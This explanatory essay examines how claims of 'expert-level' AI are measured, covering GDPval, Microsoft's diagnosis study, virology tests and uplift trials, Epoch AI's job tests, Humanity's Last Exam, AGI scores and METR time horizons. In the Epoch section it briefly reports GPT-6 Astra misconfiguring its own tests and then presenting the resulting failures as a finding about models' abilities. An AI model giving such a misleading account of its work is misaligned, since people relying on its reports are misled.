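"PhD-level" refers to a qualification, while "expert-level" usually refers to a kind of paid work. Calling a model "expert-level" can mean that it answers a profession's questions, produces work as good as a professional's, could hold the job, or can help an untrained person do the work. People who have one of these abilities tend to have the others, but a model can have only one.

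### OpenAI's GDPval

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* described GPT-5.2 Thinking as the company's first model to perform "at or above a human expert level". The evidence was GDPval, a test of office work on which the model beat or tied professionals in 70.9% of comparisons.

To choose the tasks for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it picked about five mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. It used GPT-4o to classify the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation as digital or non-digital. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance and frequency.

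This gave 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work, each with a request, any files it needed and a finished deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The published comparisons use 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, so small and large occupations count equally in the average. Half of the 220 take a professional five hours or less. The paper gives the average length of the 220 as 404 minutes in one place and 9.5 hours in another.

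GDPval leaves out manual work. It also leaves out tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people, which make up much of a lawyer's or manager's week.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to select fields by their share of GDP, because AI affects the economy so unevenly. Their benchmark omits government and real estate and includes chip design and quantitative trading. They are promoting a rival product, but the disagreement is real. GDPval's selection suits claims about office work in general, and theirs claims about where the most expensive models are worth paying for.

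### What "wins or ties" counts

Other professionals from the same occupation saw the request and ranked the unlabelled deliverables, which took more than an hour per comparison. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. Graders could sometimes guess who or what had produced a deliverable, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

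If some comparisons end in ties, two equally good workers will each "win or tie" more than half the time. With 20% ties, the figure for both would be 60%. Losses are easier to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. It lost the other 52.4%, which is more than it won, however many ties there were. GPT-5.2 lost only 29.1%. Unless at least 41.8% of its comparisons were ties, it won more often than it lost, and OpenAI's claim holds on this measure.

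The paper also says models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit the 47.6% unless the two figures measure different things.

Two graders agreed 71% of the time. Random disagreement largely cancels out over 1,980 comparisons, but a taste that graders share still affects the result. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. A client who cares more about correct calculations than about how the slides look could reasonably prefer GPT-5, although Claude won more comparisons.

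Some of the losses also had little to do with professional skill. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. A general-purpose prompt that told the model to check its files before submitting them got rid of the squares and raised its win rate by five points.

The requests included details that professionals routinely have to work out for themselves when a manager sends a two-line email, such as where in the files to find the data and how to approach the problem. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details like these. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

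### Mistakes and checking time

A narrow loss and a disaster count equally in a win rate. Patwardhan and colleagues had additional experts rate a sample of the deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so the 3% corresponds to at most about 2% of all its deliverables. Nobody rated the professionals' deliverables in this way, so there is no human rate for comparison. In another 23% of the ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version.

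Somebody has to find the bad deliverables, and this changes what an "expert-level" model is worth. Suppose that a professional gives each task to the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's working time, R is the time the review takes, w is the model's win rate and H is the time the professional would need alone. On the 220 tasks, R averaged 109 minutes and H 404. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so T is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is only slightly faster than working without the model.

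| Model | Win rate | Speed-up with no checking | Speed-up with one try, then redo by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

With these review times, a model has to produce acceptable work more than about 28% of the time to save any time. At 70.9%, the speed-up would be about 1.75 times. The formula probably underestimates the time saved, because people can often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again, and they review faster with practice. But it also assumes that reviewers catch every serious error, and it leaves out the consequences of missing one.

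### Deliverables and the work around them

Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, compare what a job requires someone to deliver with what a benchmark checks. They examined one public GDPval task, in which the model acts as a federal grant manager and writes a tool for assessing the risk of grant applicants. In a real office, someone would also have to approve the tool, file it and record the approval. GDPval does not include these steps and is not presented as testing them, so Hua and colleagues treat their omission as a limit on what the score can support rather than a fault in the test.

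They did find faults in the task's public 54-point marking scheme. The request says that the tool must work for all types of applicant and makes an exception for conflicts of interest, but the scheme checks neither. This affects scores based on the marking scheme more than the expert comparisons behind the 70.9%, since a human grader may notice such omissions. The task is also only one of 220.

Their evidence is stronger for APEX-SWE, a programming benchmark, because they audited all 25 public tasks of one type. In 13 of them, a deliverable with wrong data could pass every test. One task is to write a script that uploads a list of users. A script that uploaded only the first user passed all six tests, and so did one that scrambled every email address.

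The choice of deliverables matters even more than how graders check them. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Like GDPval, it counts how often evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. The agents first tested included GPT-5, which has a 39% win rate on GDPval. Neither benchmark's figure is wrong, but each is a very poor guide to the other. Many of the freelance projects need 3D models or video, which may be much harder for current AI to produce than documents.

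Newer GDPval results are often given as ratings instead of percentages. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* gives models a command line and a web browser for the same 220 tasks, then uses blind pairwise comparisons of their work to produce ratings like Chatbot Arena's. These ratings rank the models but don't on their own show how often any of them matches a professional, so they can't be used to update the 70.9%. They also don't show how many steps a model takes, which affects the cost of the work. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on GDPval tasks in September, it took 24 steps per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

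### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that an AI system had correctly diagnosed 85.5% of a set of difficult medical cases, while experienced physicians averaged 20%. The announcement, titled *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, was based on the study *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025).

The researchers took 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which regularly publishes the records of a hospital conference where specialists work through a puzzling case. They turned each case into an interactive exercise. The doctor or AI system reads a short summary, then asks questions or orders tests, each with a price. A language model with access to the full record provides only the information requested, and makes up a plausible result if the record doesn't contain one. Another model compares the final diagnosis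 with the published one.

This is closer to a doctor's work than an exam question that lists every relevant finding, because the player has to decide what to ask. It also puts doctors and AI systems through the same procedure. Its weaknesses are the choice of cases and the conditions the doctors worked under.

The journal prints these cases because they are unusual and instructive. The 21 doctors were generalists from the United States and Britain with 5 to 20 years of experience, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Their 20% score is good evidence that the system knows more about rare diseases than a single generalist does. It is weak evidence of how the system compares with specialists, and weaker evidence of how it would handle the colds, sore backs and anxious but healthy patients of an ordinary clinic.

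All the patients in the test had something to find, so the test can't measure false alarms. Suppose one patient in 1,000 with a certain complaint has a rare disease, and a system flags every patient who has it and 5% of those who don't. The system would score 100% on a test made up only of real cases, but among all patients with the complaint it would raise about 50 false alarms for every real case.

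The doctors worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI tools. Banning search made sense because a doctor could have found the case and its answer in a published journal. But doctors stuck on a strange case normally look things up and ask someone, and the study had no group that could do so. The 65-point gap between the system and the doctors could be slightly or much smaller if the doctors had those aids.

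The results also depend on the system's settings. The system uses a language model, OpenAI's o3 in the main results, to play a panel of doctors who debate what to do next. The version that scored 85.5% ordered about $7,200 worth of tests and visits per case, more than twice the doctors' average of about $3,000. Another version scored 80% at a cost of about $2,400. The 85% accuracy and the lower cost than doctors therefore come from different versions of Microsoft's system. Without the panel, o3 scored 79% at a cost of about $7,900, so most of the accuracy came from the underlying model, and the panel mainly saved money.

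### Virology: answering questions and helping novices

In virology, researchers have measured both how well models answer specialists' questions and how much they help people without training.

Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) wrote the *Virology Capabilities Test* with dozens of virologists. It has 322 questions, many with images, about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Practising virologists, who could use the internet and answered only questions matched to their own specialities, averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. On the questions matched to each expert's specialities, o3 outscored 94% of the experts. Officials and laboratories have since cited this last figure widely.

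This is a better human baseline than most, because the experts had reference material and stayed within their fields. But only a few dozen took part, so if one more of them had outscored the model, the 94% would have been two or three points lower.

The scoring rule also makes both scores look low and the gap between them look large. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Suppose for simplicity that every question has five statements and that errors are independent. Someone who judges 74% of statements correctly would then get 0.74⁵, or 22%, of the questions right, and someone who judges 85% correctly would get 44%. A model with twice the experts' score might therefore be only 11 points better on individual statements. Strict marking is still defensible, because a single wrong judgement in a laboratory can ruin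 the whole procedure.

An average expert score of 22% could also mean that some official answers reflect one laboratory's habits. If experts in the same speciality answer a question differently, it may be very hard, or it may have no single right answer.

The test measures the quality of troubleshooting advice for a well-described problem. A novice also has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, recognise good advice and carry it out by hand. To find out whether a model helps with all of that, researchers need an uplift study, an experiment that compares how people perform with and without AI help.

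*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest real-laboratory test of this kind that bears directly on the virology result. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the AI models of the time. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed a core set of laboratory tasks. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) did so.

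That difference is far from statistically significant, but the trial is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. With so few successes, the results are consistent with AI halving or doubling the completion rate. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

The secondary results slightly favour AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group. None of these differences was statistically significant by itself. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is more useful for planning the next study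 than for settling whether AI helps.

The trial rules out the simplest reading of the 94%, that anyone with a model that outscores virologists can work like a virologist. About 95% of the people using models of the same generation as o3 could not complete the core tasks. The trial doesn't show what experienced biologists could do with the same models, or what novices could do with more time or with the more capable models released since.

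Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, point out that misuse tests essentially test a human-AI team, and argue that looking at the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risks. In this trial, the model's score alone instead suggested more help than novices got. Either error is possible because a team's result depends on the person's skill as well as the model's.

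Results also depend on how people use the model. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study of creative work in which non-experts came closer to expert quality when a model commented on their drafts, while experts did worse when a model wrote the drafts for them. An uplift result therefore applies to a particular group of users and way of working, and it depends on what the comparison group had. Novices with the internet are harder to improve on than novices with nothing, and they are the relevant comparison for measuring what AI adds to the resources people already have.

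Uplift studies are slow and expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues propose using cheap tests of the model alone for routine screening and saving trials with human participants for systems close to release. The novice trial took place in the summer of 2025 and its results came out in February 2026. By then, the laboratories had newer models.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

None of the tests so far measures whether a model could hold a job. Epoch AI came closer by giving models its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, one of its researchers describes trying to hand over his regular tasks to the best AI agents, which failed all of them.

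In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a larger round, giving six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received roughly the context a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

GDPval's graders judged which of two deliverables was better, whereas Epoch asked whether it would accept the work from an employee and listed the criteria for each task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave a task to the model.

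The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra was asked to test other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A grader who saw only the finished report might have thought it looked professional, but an employer who acted on it would have been relying on a set-up mistake. When Fable 5.1 was asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style from many examples, it crammed in too much information, while Epoch's own designer produced a simple, uncluttered chart.

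The conclusion was the same for newer models. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie for first place on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious problem when they have to check their own drafts. The best result was in data-centre analysis, where two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

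A model can score 82% on average and still complete no tasks acceptably when acceptable work must meet every criterion. If a task had ten independent criteria and a model met each of them 82% of the time, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. Employers often apply standards this way, since a wrong conclusion can make a report unusable even if its charts are excellent.

The test is harder than a job in one respect, because each model had one attempt and no feedback. An employee's first draft often needs revision too, but the employee can improve it after colleagues comment. A model that met 82% of the criteria at first might meet them all after a round of comments. In other respects, the test is easier than a job. Each task is separate, so a model doesn't have to remember last month's decisions, manage competing deadlines or decide what to work on next.

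Epoch is also a single small employer that mostly does research about AI. Its results may not carry over to an insurance office, where more of the work may follow fixed rules. Epoch's results are still better evidence about employment than GDPval's 70.9%, because the people who judged the work knew what it was for and would have had to use it.

The finding that no model passed any task also depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept. Before publishing the October results, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks as models master them, models could keep failing every task on the test while taking over more of its staff's work.

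## Percentages of knowledge, intelligence and work

A claim that AI is a certain percentage of the way to a goal depends on what 100% would be. In the February 2025 Fortune article *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*, McKenna (2025) wrote that AI might already have come "more than a quarter of the way" to knowing more than humanity does. The evidence was that deep research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and compiles reports, had scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge in more than 100 subjects.

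A system that scored 100% would have given the official answer to every question on the exam, which had about 3,000 questions at the time and 2,500 in its final version. Specialists wrote the questions and knew the answers, so a system could score 100% without knowing anything that humans don't. It would get no marks for solving an open problem.

The fraction also depends on the test. Gemini Ultra scored 90% on MMLU in 2023. By the same reasoning, that score would have put AI nine-tenths of the way there, more than a year before deep research's score put it at a quarter. McKenna's own article also includes a different endpoint. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on both tests, said that AI would have matched humans in this respect once models scored over 50% on the new one. Deep research was already more than halfway to that score.

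### How Humanity's Last Exam was made

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI wanted to write an exam that the models of 2024 would fail. According to Scale AI, the two organisations offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and nearly 1,000 people contributed. The organisers tested every submitted question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced a question the models could not answer. Expert reviewers then chose the final set from these.

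Roughly four attempts in five failed because a model answered correctly. Initial scores would have been far higher on an exam made up of all the attempts. It is impossible to say how much higher, because contributors may have reworded a question several times until the models got it wrong, and one model's correct answer could be enough to rule out a question that the others had missed.

This kind of filter can lower scores even when the models have not changed. Suppose specialists submit 100 questions, and an older model can answer 60 of them while a newer model can answer the same 60 and another 20. If the organisers remove every question the older model got right, 40 remain. The older model's score falls from 60% to 0%, and the newer model's falls from 80% to 50%.

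Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the low first scores were partly by design, and the University of Sydney (2026) gave its readers the same explanation. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% rather than zero because a model's answers vary from one run to the next and because about a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, which allows lucky guesses. The 8% is therefore a poor measure of how much o1 knew. The exam is much better for showing what later models can do that the models of 2024 could not, which is its intended purpose.

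### From 8% to 74.2%

In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, 66 points above o1's score less than two years earlier. The increase is large, but the two scores are not quite comparable because o1 worked without tools.

Tools and supporting software can raise a model's score considerably. *SciMaster* (2025) describes a system built around the open model DeepSeek-R1. In July 2025 the system scored 32.1%, the first score above 30%. Giving the model tools added 3.4 points, and having it criticise and rewrite its answers added another 9.5. A final step that chose among the answers supplied the rest of the improvement. Anyone who uses the whole system benefits from these gains, but they are weak evidence that the underlying model knows more.

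Some of the official answers are wrong, as in other benchmarks. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of them, and with about 18% in a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions using outside specialists, AI models and in-house reviewers. It passed 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain.

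The 73% figure probably overstates how much of the exam is faulty. The uncertain questions include many that needed expertise the reviewers lacked, and some corrections apparently concerned only the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score. The models' results give a better estimate. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up between 18% and 33% of the exam. The lower figure is close to Phan and colleagues' estimate.

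The gain of 7 to 10 points may be a little generous, for two reasons. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. They also had AI models try each question eight times to help find the faults. This method is more likely to flag questions where the models agree on an answer that differs from the official one than questions where a model matched a wrong official answer. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits the problem but may not remove it.

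The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis classifies half as reasoning questions and half as knowledge questions, and gives each model one try without tools. In October 2026 it measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68%, with a 95% interval from about 65% to 71%. This score isn't comparable with Fable 5.2's 74.2%, because the questions and the tools both differ.

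In early 2025, Frank Downing of the investment firm ARK Invest, whom McKenna quotes, thought that models could saturate the exam within 12 months, "effectively surpassing expert-level technical knowledge and reasoning capability". Twelve months later, Live Science gave the best score as 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. If Live Science's figure is right, models fell just short of 50%, and faulty questions may account for the difference.

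Models have now scored well above 50% on the exam, but passing that mark turned out to be less informative than Hendrycks and Downing had suggested. By November 2026 AI had settled famous open problems in mathematics, yet the best models still did not meet Epoch AI's standard for its own staff on any task. No one could have inferred either fact from the exam scores. Phan and colleagues were more careful in their paper, writing that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest the ability to do independent research, or artificial general intelligence (AGI).

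### The 90% that human experts are said to score

Many accounts of the exam give a human score for comparison. Live Science writes, without citing a source, that human experts "score around 90% in their respective domains". *ReThinker* (2026), a research paper about a system for scientific reasoning, puts experts' average accuracy above 90%. IntuitionLabs' *AI Benchmark Explained* also gives about 90%, citing two other websites.

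Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, report no human score. Another IntuitionLabs page says no overall figure has been directly measured, and Steel.dev's *Humanity's Last Exam*, an entry in a register of benchmarks, lists the human score as "N/A". The 90% figure seems to have spread from one secondary account to another. Someone may have inferred it from the fact that experts wrote the questions, but experts who can answer their own questions can't necessarily answer their colleagues' questions.

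It is also unlikely as a guess. An expert who disagrees with the official answer is marked wrong, so if experts dispute about 15% of the answers, their average should be no higher than about 85%. Experts did take GPQA in their own fields, and they averaged between 65% and 81%. Every GPQA question gave them four options, while about three-quarters of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam have no options.

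An inflated human score makes AI look weaker than the evidence supports. IntuitionLabs used the 90% figure to calculate a gap of 60 to 80 points between experts and models. The choice of figure matters even more now that model scores are closer to expert scores. Fable 5.2's 74.2% is well below an expert average of 90% but above one of 70%, and nobody has done the measurement that would establish what experts average.

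Even if the 90% figure were accurate, it would describe a panel of specialists, as the GPQA averages do. If the exam had 100 subjects of equal size, a scientist who got 90% in one and 5% in each of the other 99 would have a total of just under 6%, lower than o1's. The real exam leans heavily towards mathematics, so a mathematician would do better than this and a classicist perhaps worse.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which tests models on short puzzles that people find easy, measured its human baseline. Four people tried each of 315 candidate questions with pen and paper, and 80.3% of their 1,260 answers were right. The paper then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with some others, and kept 136. People had answered those correctly 90.8% of the time (494 of 544 answers).

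*Humanity's First Exam* kept only questions with a human score of at least 75%, so the 90.8% is partly a result of selection, just as o1's 8% was. As with GPQA Diamond, a new group of people would probably score somewhat lower. But the paper gives the number of people, the conditions and the figure before selection, so readers can estimate how much selection contributed.

### An AGI score of 57%

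*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The score covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of work on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that passes all the tasks scores 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

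| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The 100% score is set by definition, and a real well-educated adult might not reach it. The sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of the Guardian Council in Iran, and plenty of graduates would miss at least one. If such an adult would score 85%, then GPT-5 was closer to the human level than 57% suggests.

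The ten-point limit on each ability also holds the score down. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, which here extends only as far as calculus. A model that proved theorems no mathematician could prove would get the same 10 points. The total therefore leaves out most of AI's progress in mathematics since then, although it would rise if a model could remember what it learned last week. The limit is reasonable for a definition based on breadth, but it makes the percentage a bad summary of what AI can do.

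Then there are the weights. The total is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀,

where s is the share of the available points that the model got for an ability, w is the weight of that ability, and the weights add up to 1. Hendrycks and colleagues set every weight to 0.1 to prioritise breadth. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, the theory fixes the list of abilities but leaves the weights and the method of combining them to whoever applies it. Since Hendrycks and colleagues published the ten scores, anyone can try other weights.

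| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal parts, as published | 27% | 57% |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged, nine equal parts | 28% | 61% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics 20% each; the other seven share 40% | 41% | 74% |
| Working memory, storage and retrieval 20% each; the other seven share 40% | 24% | 44% |
| Half for bodily skills, half for four mental abilities | 13% | 39% |

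The last row uses the weights from *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework that draws on the same theory but gives half of the total to sensorimotor ability, meaning perception and movement. The other half is the average of quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. GPT-5 gets 39% if each kind of reasoning is given the closest of the ten published scores and sensorimotor ability is given zero because the model has no body. Without the sensorimotor half, it would get 78%.

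Each of these weightings could be reasonable. An employer who needs text and calculations might prefer the third row, and someone who wants an assistant that learns on the job might prefer the fourth. So the same test results could have put GPT-5 at 39%, 57% or 74% of the way to AGI. But no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 scored higher on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three.

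A plain average also lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that in people, an extreme deficiency in one area usually impairs the whole, and proposes using a family of averages in its place:

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and smaller values of p penalise uneven scores more. At p = 0.5, GPT-5 falls from 57% to 49% and GPT-4 from 27% to 15%. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together. Both models then get 0%, because both scored 0% on storing new memories.

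That zero is as fragile as the 57%. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on memory storage, its geometric mean would have been 39%. The objection behind the formula is still sound, because an assistant that forgets everything overnight can't do many jobs, however good it is at mathematics. For judging which jobs an assistant can do, the ten separate scores are more useful than any average of them.

### The Iceberg Index: 11.7% of wages

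*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI can technically perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion. The visible part of the iceberg is computing and technology work, where people already use AI heavily, and it accounts for 2.2% of wages. The 11.7% also includes administrative, financial and professional work.

The whole here is the total pay of the American workforce. To estimate the share that AI can do, Chopra and colleagues started with a government database of the skills that each of 923 occupations requires. They then catalogued more than 13,000 AI tools and had a language model predict, from each tool's description, which skills the tool could perform, and people reviewed the predictions. A skill counts as automatable if a tool exists that a language model could use for the relevant tasks. The index weights each skill by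 its importance and prevalence, and then by the wages involved.

This method shows that a tool for the work exists but doesn't measure how well the tool does it. Chopra and colleagues also assume that a skill AI has shown in one occupation carries over to others, which they say makes the result an upper bound. The index is too low in other respects, because it leaves out robots and counts only finished products, not everything the best models can do. It also describes the tools of 2025.

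Chopra and colleagues' checks on their method are weaker than they look. They sorted states into three groups by predicted exposure, and again by actual use of Anthropic's Claude. The two sortings put 69% of states in the same group, compared with a little over a third if the sorting were random. But this check covered only the 2.2% figure for technology work, so it doesn't confirm the larger figure. Another check found that people tend to move between occupations the index rates as similar, which supports its description of the jobs more than its estimate of what AI can do in them.

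The index measures a share of wages and counts parts of jobs, but a headline could easily misreport the result as "AI can replace 11.7% of workers". Suppose 1,000 workers earn the same salary and AI can do 11.7% of each one's work. The index is 11.7%, but AI can't replace any of them. The index would be the same if AI could do all the work of 117 workers and none of the work of the rest. Chopra and colleagues state that the index doesn't predict job losses. They give the example of financial analysts, who they say will not disappear even if AI can handle much of their routine document work.

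Here too, the percentage depends on what it is a share of. Chopra and colleagues also report that AI can perform about 16% of classified labour tasks, whereas the 11.7% is a share of wages. Both figures can be right, and a writer who wants a larger or smaller number can choose between them.

### Why 60% need not be twice 30%

A model whose test score rises from 30% to 60% answers twice as many questions correctly. That means twice the ability only if the score measures ability on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as length and money do. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race.

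A test score is on a ratio scale as a count of correct answers, but it may be only ordinal as a measure of knowledge or intelligence. In the invented exam above, the two models scored 60% and 80% before the organisers removed the easy questions, and 0% and 50% afterwards. The order stayed the same, but the gap grew from 20 points to 50, and the ratio went from one and a third to infinity. There is no natural mixture of easy and hard questions, so neither version is a better measure of how much more the newer model knows.

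The AGI scores have the same problem. GPT-5's total is 2.1 times GPT-4's with the published weights, but the ratio ranges from 1.8 to 3.1 with the other weights in the table. The claim that GPT-5 is "more than twice as intelligent" therefore depends on the weights as much as on the models.

The Iceberg Index uses a better unit, dollars. A dollar is worth the same anywhere on the scale, so $1.2 trillion is more than five times $211 billion. But part of the calculation is less solid, because it relies on analysts' and workers' ratings of each skill's importance from 1 to 5, and a skill rated 4 isn't necessarily twice as important as one rated 2.

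Composite indexes combine several scales, and their makers have to decide how much of one is worth how much of another. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of nine tests. HLE-Diamond contributes 10% of the total as a percentage of correct answers. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, contributes 15% as a rating from head-to-head comparisons. To turn the rating R into a fraction, Artificial Analysis uses

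(R − 500) / 2000,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. A model rated 1,000 gets 0.25 and one rated 1,500 gets 0.50, twice as much. If the formula subtracted nothing, they would get 0.50 and 0.75. The ratings themselves have no true zero, so there is no fact about which ratio is right.

The weights also determine how much a gain on one test counts relative to a gain on another. Gaining 200 rating points on AA-Briefcase adds 1.5 points to the index, the same as correctly answering 150 more of the 1,000 questions on HLE-Diamond. Someone who cares mostly about science questions would want different weights, which might reverse the ranking of two models with close scores.

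Updates to the index can also change a model's score. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 61, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5. Two weeks later, after an update that made the grading more reliable, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Opus 5 at 63. The order of the models stayed largely the same, but the two-point correction was twice the size of Opus 5's lead in July. By November the index was in its fifth version, with different tests, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. The scores of 63 and 65 come from different versions of the index, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress since August.

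## Task length as a measure: the METR time horizon

Hours, like dollars, have equal steps and a true zero, so they avoid some of the problems of index points. METR, a nonprofit, uses them to measure AI capability. A model's time horizon is the length of task that METR estimates the model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled human needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and gave horizons of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025.

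Many people know the measure only from METR's chart, which plots models' time horizons against their release dates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites a Google DeepMind engineer who thought many people first encountered the argument that AI would matter a great deal through METR's work.

### How METR calculates a horizon

The original study used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. In an eight-hour task, the goal is to make a program that tests trading strategies run at 30 times its original speed.

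METR first times people on the tasks. It pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to work as quickly as they can from the same instructions the models get. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 2.5. When METR has no usable times, a researcher or an outside expert estimates the length.

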